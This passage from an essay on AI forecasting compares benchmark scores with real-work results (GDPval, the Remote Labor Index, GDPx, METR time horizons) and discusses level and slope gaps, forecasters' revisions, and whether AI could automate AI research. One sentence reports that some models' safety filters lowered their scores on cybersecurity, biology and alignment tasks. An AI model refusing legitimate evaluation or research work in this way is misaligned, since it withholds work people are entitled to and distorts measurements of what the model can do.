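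Claude Fable 5's rate is almost twice that of Claude Opus 4.8 but, as with progress through Pokémon, such a jump doesn't have to mean that the model has suddenly gained a missing ability. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) found little sign of sudden jumps in more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering over 6,000 tasks, and concluded that progress is mostly broad and continuous. But their tasks were text-based and of a kind that language models can attempt, so the result may not extend to animation or architecture.

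### Why GDPval scores look higher

Models have scored much higher on OpenAI's GDPval than on the Remote Labor Index. *DAYJOB* (2026), a paper on a newer benchmark, describes GDPval as 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Experts compare a model's deliverable with a professional's and choose the better one. When OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025, it reported that experts had rated just under half of Claude Opus 4.1's deliverables as good as or better than the professional's. A month later, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index scored 2.5 percent.

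Comparing a model's deliverable with a professional's is a more lenient test than requiring it to meet every criterion. If a model and a professional each meet each of 20 independent criteria 95 percent of the time, and the expert prefers the deliverable with fewer faults, the model's work has no faults in 36 percent of cases but wins or ties in about 66 percent. A weaker model that meets each criterion 90 percent of the time produces faultless work in only 12 percent of cases, but still wins or ties against the same professional in 39 percent. This difference in grading can explain much of the gap between the GDPval results and the 3 percent on AA-Briefcase.

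The gap between agents' results on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index is more likely to come from the kind of work than from the standard, since both compare agents' work with a professional's. Many freelance projects end in a 3D model, an animation or an audio file, which an agent has to make with specialised tools and may not be able to inspect properly. Reports and other office documents are closer to the text that language models produce best.

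GDPval also leaves out much of the preparation. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis criticized the benchmark for putting every detail the model needs in the prompt, when gathering those details is a large part of most jobs. *DAYJOB* reports that graders considered 89 percent of the 220 tasks in GDPval's public subset well specified. Well-specified tasks are easier to grade fairly, but people at work rarely get instructions that clear.

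Disagreement between graders also raises weak models' win rates. According to Under30CEO, human experts agreed on only 71 percent of GDPval comparisons. If the disagreements came from random errors and there were no ties, each expert would be wrong about 18 percent of the time. A model whose work was better in 20 percent of comparisons would then appear to win 31 percent. The same errors would lower strong models' win rates, so a model whose work was better in 80 percent of comparisons would appear to win 69 percent.

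In November 2026, SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a test that puts models into simulated workplaces with a default time limit of eight hours per task. In the finance scenario, an investment fund is buying about 62 percent of a snack company for $880 million, and the model has to find the facts in about 2,000 files. The best model completed 12 percent of the whole test, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. Some models' safety filters lowered their scores in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, so the totals don't reflect ability alone.

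GDPx and GDPval differ in their tasks, their grading and the models tested, so the drop to 12 percent can't show how much of the earlier success depended on complete instructions. A direct test would give the same models the same GDPval tasks twice, once with all the details in the prompt and once with the details scattered through a folder of old messages. AA-Briefcase comes closest to this, and the drop there was modest, at about 15 points.

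OpenAI has moved towards longer assignments too. IBTimes UK reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than its predecessor on GDPval v2, which draws on projects in consulting, finance and design. But GDPval v2 is internal to OpenAI, so outsiders can't check the tasks or the grading.

### More agents and the same earnings

If agents were already doing professional work well, we might expect to see it in companies' earnings. McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, found that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27 percent a year earlier. But the share reporting any effect of AI on earnings before interest and taxes stayed at 37 percent.

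Hong and colleagues suggest that savings are small because a person still has to check and fix every piece of the agents' work, and that savings should grow quickly once agents can complete whole tasks to the required standard. Poor work can also create costs for others. Jones describes a 2025 survey by the coaching company BetterUp and a Stanford laboratory in which 40 percent of 1,150 US workers said they had received low-quality AI-generated work in the past month. The organisations estimated the lost productivity at $9 million a year for a workforce of 10,000, or $900 per person.

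The McKinsey figures are weak evidence for this explanation, because the share could also have stayed flat for other reasons:

- Companies that started scaling up agents during the year had to pay for software, training and reorganisation before they could gain anything.
- The work may get stuck at a later stage, as it did at the software company where human reviewers couldn't keep up with the extra code.
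- Companies may use the time they save to do more or better work, and competition may force them to pass savings on to customers.
- Earnings change for many reasons, and a finance department may be unable to tell how much of a change is due to agents.
- The survey question counts companies, so one whose gain grew from 1 to 5 percent of earnings would count the same in both years.

In the last case, the total effect on earnings could have grown a great deal while the share of companies reporting an effect stayed at 37 percent. The companies newly scaling up agents may also have been among those that already reported an effect from other uses of AI. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow the same companies over several years, record when each handed a given task to agents, and compare its costs for that task with those of companies that hadn't yet done so.

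## What the gap does to forecasts

Flat earnings don't show whether agents are improving more slowly at real work than on benchmarks or are just further behind. This matters when using a benchmark trend to predict when agents will be able to do a job. If they are just further behind, the date is delayed by a fixed amount, but if they are improving more slowly, the delay is longer for forecasts further into the future.

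### How long a gap delays real work

If there is only a level gap, so that horizons on benchmarks and real work double at the same rate, real work lags benchmarks by *d* × log₂ *k* months, where *d* is the doubling time in months and *k* is how many times shorter the real horizons are. METR found that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than in other domains, which gives a realistic range for *k*. Closing a gap of that size takes 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or 21 to 27 months if horizons double every four months and 37 to 47 months if they double every seven.

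At these rates, a hundredfold gap delays automation by about two to four years, rather than decades. If a forecaster's estimate of *k* is off by a factor of two, the predicted date is off by only one doubling time.

A slope gap has a larger effect. Suppose benchmark horizons double every four months and real ones every seven. After *t* months, the ratio between them has grown by a factor of

2^(*t*/4 − *t*/7)

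which is about six after two years. A 40-fold gap would become almost 240-fold.

Suppose agents have a horizon of 16 hours on a benchmark and 24 minutes on real tasks, a 40-fold gap. If the benchmark horizon doubled every four months, it would reach 167 hours, a working month, in about 14 months. The real-task horizon would get there 21 months later if it doubled at the same rate, and 47 months later if it doubled every seven months. In the slower case, each further doubling of the target would add three months to the delay.

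The rate of progress on the benchmark is also uncertain. In its January note, METR expects a one-month horizon in 2030, based on a doubling every six to seven months. At the faster rate of recent years, that would happen in 2027. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the recent acceleration could be a statistical artifact. That interval spans almost four doublings, or 15 months of progress at the faster rate.

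### Evidence on the slope

Most comparisons between benchmarks and messier work show that models perform clearly worse on the messier work, but there is little sign that they improve more slowly on it. Models improved about as fast on the messier half of METR's tasks as on the cleaner half, and time horizons for computer use grew about as fast as those for programming. Maintainers' acceptance of AI-written patches rose more slowly than test scores, but the difference could be due to chance. Self-driving was the main exception to this pattern.

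METR's doubling time also seems robust for the tasks it covers. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis but treated the human times as uncertain instead of exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether the people METR timed on harder tasks were also more skilled, a pattern that could change the doubling time.

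The most detailed data on how fast agents are improving at real work come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at tasks its own researchers gave them from January to July. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimated from these data that agents succeeded without human help 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes. July's results were similar to the average for the whole period, so on his reading, the length of task that agents could complete at that rate had barely changed in seven months.

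That comparison is a weak test of whether progress had stopped. If the horizon had doubled every four months, July's figure would have been about 1.7 times the mid-period figure, or 25 minutes instead of 15. Researchers also used agents much more by the summer, so the later months probably dominate the average, and the expected difference would be even smaller. OpenAI reports that success rates generally rose between January and July.

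According to the November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose between March and October from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

These percentages allow a rough estimate of both horizons if each range of task lengths is treated as a single length, its geometric midpoint. Fitting METR's type of curve then gives a 50 percent horizon of about 51 minutes in March and two hours and 13 minutes in October. That is a doubling every five months, close to the pace on METR's own tasks. The 80 percent horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes, which would be a doubling every 19 months.

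The two results differ because the curve became flatter. In March, an agent's odds of success halved when a task doubled in length, but in October they fell by only a little over a third. Agents had become much better at long tasks they had usually failed, but apparently not at avoiding failures on short ones. OpenAI and Naam may therefore both be right about the same data.

The 80 percent figures are less certain than the 50 percent ones because they extend the curve to tasks far shorter than two hours. All of these estimates depend on which tasks researchers give to agents. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), OpenAI warns that part of the increase may come from changes in what researchers delegate. The bias could also go the other way if researchers delegate harder work as they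 come to trust the agents.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from the November data that the gap is growing. He puts the 80 percent horizon at 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous requests and broken tools, and at nine minutes at Google. He calculates that benchmark trends predict horizons 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's.

Part of this gap comes from extrapolation. A horizon 33 times longer than OpenAI's 16 minutes is almost nine hours, which nobody has measured at 80 percent success. Naam gets it from a rule of thumb that five more points on the Epoch Capabilities Index double the horizon. METR's longest measured 80 percent horizon, for Claude Mythos Preview, was three to four hours by Naam's accounts, or 11 to 15 times OpenAI's figure. Much of the remaining gap could come from whose working time is used to measure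 a task's length, since contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on tasks in METR's code repository. Naam acknowledges that this could account for a factor of ten.

For computer-based work at a 50 percent success rate, the evidence favours a level gap with a similar slope. For work that has to succeed at least 80 percent of the time, OpenAI's data point towards a slope gap, but they cover less than a year at one company. There is hardly any evidence on the slope for errands, teamwork or physical chores.

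### Tests that designers build from failures

Low scores on new tests can instead lead forecasters to underestimate AI progress. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* bases its prediction partly on models' poor scores at the time on the ARC-AGI tests, which people found easy. But benchmark designers usually choose tasks that current models fail, so a low score at launch partly reflects that choice.

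Suppose a model has an 80 percent chance of completing any task, and a designer keeps only the tasks it fails on one attempt. The model's launch score is zero, but it would score 80 percent on a second attempt without having improved. If the model instead always fails the same fifth of tasks, its score stays at zero even though it can do the other four-fifths. Real tests fall somewhere between these two cases. For Humanity's First Exam, Google DeepMind required only one wrong answer, from any of five earlier models. Humanity's Last Exam, a separate and much harder test, excluded questions that the best models could already answer.

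Several tests that once seemed to show a lasting weakness have had steep gains since.

| Test | Early best score | Later score | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5% (January 2025) | 65%, Claude Fable 5.1 | About 21 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (spring 2025) | 95%, GPT-6 Astra | About 18 |
| OSWorld | 42% (spring 2025) | 83.5%, Claude Opus 4.8 | About 14 |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 15.8%, Claude Fable 5 | 8 |
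| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7%, GPT-6 Astra | 6 |

The table has its own selection effect, because tests on which models made no progress attract less attention. The rows also aren't equally comparable, because Claude Fable 5.1 used tools on Humanity's Last Exam. Scores on the Remote Labor Index, the only test in the table made of work that clients had paid for, rose by the fewest points and remained far below the maximum.

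Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* attributes such steep gains to the effort developers put into a test once they see that it is within reach of current techniques. A steep rise then shows that models can learn what the test requires when developers try, but developers may not give ordinary chores the same attention. This weakens an optimistic reading of the table, but it doesn't support sceptical arguments that depend on the old scores.

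### How forecasters allow for the gap

Epoch AI's 2025 essay *Where's my ten minute AGI?* asked why agents with a one-hour horizon had not taken over work that takes people ten minutes. It gave three reasons: horizons differ widely between domains, real work often needs far more than 50 percent reliability, and real tasks are hard to separate from the work around them.

Time horizons depend heavily on the domain. A similar analysis based on chess would have given computers horizons of hours or days in the early 1990s, although they could do almost no other intellectual work. The required reliability matters just as much. Extending the best model's curve from 50 to 99 percent success cut its horizon from an hour to less than a minute.

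Email is the essay's example of a task that is hard to separate from its context. A model can write a polite reply in seconds, but a reply to a job offer depends on whether the user wants the job and when they are free. A reply about a project may depend on a conversation nobody recorded. It is easy to give the model access to a calendar, but giving it everything the user knows would mean recording much of that person's working life.

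The essay concludes that METR's doubling time deserves more weight than any particular horizon. That is sensible if agents' horizons on ordinary work are shorter but grow at the same rate. However, the essay has no separate evidence that the rates match. One of its examples, agents' low scores on OSWorld, was also soon out of date. AI Productivity reports that GPT-5.4 reached 75 percent on a revised version in March 2026, slightly above the human score. Yet GPT-5.4 completed only 6.5 percent of errands on live websites, which still fits the essay's argument.

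The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a method called "benchmarks and gaps" for *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario about the automation of AI research. The forecasters estimated when AI would reach the ceiling of RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research problems. They then listed abilities that a system with a top score might still lack, such as handling large codebases or working without outside feedback, and added time for each gap.

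This method makes the assumptions about the gap explicit, so a critic can dispute them one at a time. But the forecasters had to judge how long most of the gaps would take to close with little data. Omitting a gap would make the forecast date too early, and a single advance that closed several gaps at once would make it too late.

The group has since changed its forecasts several times. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* (November 2025), Marcus welcomed the news that one of the scenario's creators now expected a later date. Early in 2026, the group graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and judged that progress on its numerical measures had been about two-thirds as fast as predicted.

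Within months, forecasters were moving their dates earlier again. One milestone they track is when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In the spring, the AI Futures Project reported that its lead author's median date for that milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because the project had switched to METR's newer task suite. By November, its forecasters expected AI that could take over AI research to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Quickly, There's No Time*. One of them had previously expected it around 2030.

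The November change was mainly due to METR's investigation of Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The AI Futures forecasters concluded that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of their original scenario.

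Outsiders can't check much of this evidence because Anthropic redacted some of the key findings. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* notes that the estimate relies on Anthropic's internal measure of capability. If that measure has the same weaknesses as public benchmarks, it could rise twice as fast even if research sped up by less. Naam adds that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that higher spending appears to explain much of the acceleration.

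Assumptions about how the slope will change can shift a forecast more than any allowance for a level gap. The AI Futures Project's newer model has a setting for how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. METR points out that changing this setting alone can move the predicted arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050. Even a 100-fold level gap delays the forecast by less than four years at a seven-month doubling time.

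In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects to METR's 50 percent success threshold. When METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview came out in May 2026, some commentators said the model had "broken" the graph. Marcus replied that there was plenty of room left at 80 percent success and more at 95 percent. He also argued that a graph based on 50 percent success doesn't address reliability, which he considers the main problem with these models.

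Marcus is right about reliability, but the trend can still be informative, since 50 and 80 percent horizons grew at almost the same rate in Kwa and colleagues' study. METR has since acknowledged that the two estimates aren't fully independent, and that better performance on hard tasks can lower the 80 percent estimate. To measure horizons at 99 percent, METR would need about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, and almost none of them could be faulty. As Marcus points out, nobody has data at 99 percent, and these requirements mean that will probably stay true for some time.

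Epoch AI notes that the people METR hired succeeded at only about half of the hour-long tasks. Many gave up because they were bored or interrupted, or because they could earn more by moving on, so their success rate isn't a fair measure of what people can do. Still, it shows that nobody should compare agents with a person who always succeeds.

Marcus's forecasts have a mixed record. *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud* (Marcus, 2025) repeats his prediction that agents would remain far from reliable that year except in narrow uses. Most of the 2025 results fit that prediction. He also doubted that language models could ever be the basis of reliable agents. Progress since then hasn't settled that question, because today's agents combine language models with programs that run and check the models' work.

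Forecasters can also underestimate how fast benchmark scores will rise. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, found in 2026 that its median expert appeared to be substantially underestimating AI progress, judging by recent benchmark results. This is evidence against discounting a trend just because it looks too steep. But it doesn't show that those experts also underestimate how soon AI will do ordinary work, since a forecaster could predict benchmark scores that are too low and still overestimate what those scores mean for jobs.

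### Why one weak task can delay a whole job

A job combines many tasks, and the ones that still need a person limit how much an employer gains from automating the rest. If agents instantly complete eight hours of a ten-hour project, the project still takes a person two hours. That makes it five times faster, and further improvement on the automated work saves no more time.

OpenAI expects that the tasks hardest to automate in its own research will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. Code review became a bottleneck in the same way at software companies whose reviewers couldn't keep up with AI-written code.

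A weak link also delays the date when AI could do the whole job. Suppose a job needs five abilities, and each is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next eight years, independently of the others. On average, a single ability arrives after four years, but the last of the five arrives after 6.7. A forecaster who used the four-year average for the whole job would predict a date almost three years too early.

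Splitting a job into smaller pieces doesn't remove the problem. Epoch AI points out that if it did, a system that could do every one-second task could run the entire economy. Somebody still has to choose the pieces, pass information between them and work out which one caused a bad result.

Companies can sometimes remove a bottleneck by changing the job, even if the models don't improve. For example, a firm could give its agents written records of every decision or stop offering a service they can't handle. The missing ability would then matter less, although reorganising work this way takes time.

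### Whether AI research needs everyday skills

If AI could automate AI research, progress might speed up even while agents were still bad at errands. *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, from Situational Awareness, argues that an AI system could do machine-learning research before it could make coffee or walk around an office. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, takes a similar view in Heaven's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*. He doesn't expect systems to match people in every way by 2028, but he thinks they could transform the world without doing so.

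The case for this rests on the work AI researchers do. Clark (2026) writes in *Import AI 455* that much of it consists of tasks that take a few hours, such as cleaning data and launching experiments, and that these are now within agents' time horizons. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* similarly assumes that much of AI research is software engineering. Software is easy to check, and the experts who could design practice tasks already work at the AI companies. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares AI research with mathematics, where models improved very quickly because they could try a great many approaches.

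OpenAI's figures suggest that this first step is harder than the argument implies. Its agents succeeded on their own at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 35 percent of those that involved launching them, one of Clark's examples. They did worst at writing code for the systems that run finished models, at 25 percent. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives a success rate of 69 percent for communication tasks. The failures didn't involve physical work, so being software evidently doesn't make a task easy to automate.

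Judgment is another obstacle. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) is METR's November update on the subject. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the trend on tasks with automatic checks continued, but METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so a lab's automated researchers would need this skill, even if they could do without some everyday ones.

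Agents can speed up research without working alone. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. Those researchers still supplied most of the main ideas behind OpenAI's latest models. Their preference is good evidence that the tools are useful, but not that the tools could replace the researchers.

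Even full automation of AI research might not fix the everyday failures quickly. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that most skills take practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most kinds of work. Simulations wouldn't solve this, because automated researchers couldn't judge success at a task they didn't yet understand. If so, AI could improve rapidly at coding and mathematics while remaining unreliable at sharing work with a colleague.

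Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes the opposite view, that automated researchers would soon invent a way for models to learn from as few examples as people need. Models could then learn a new kind of work from only a little real-world data. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether better research can make up for a shortage of data. Faster progress on coding benchmarks can't settle it, because practice data are easiest to produce for code.

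How widely such systems are used would also depend on more than their abilities. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) takes the automation of AI research seriously but argues that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. A hospital or school would still have to decide what to delegate, check that the system was reliable enough and reorganise its work. Faster AI research would do little to shorten some of those steps.
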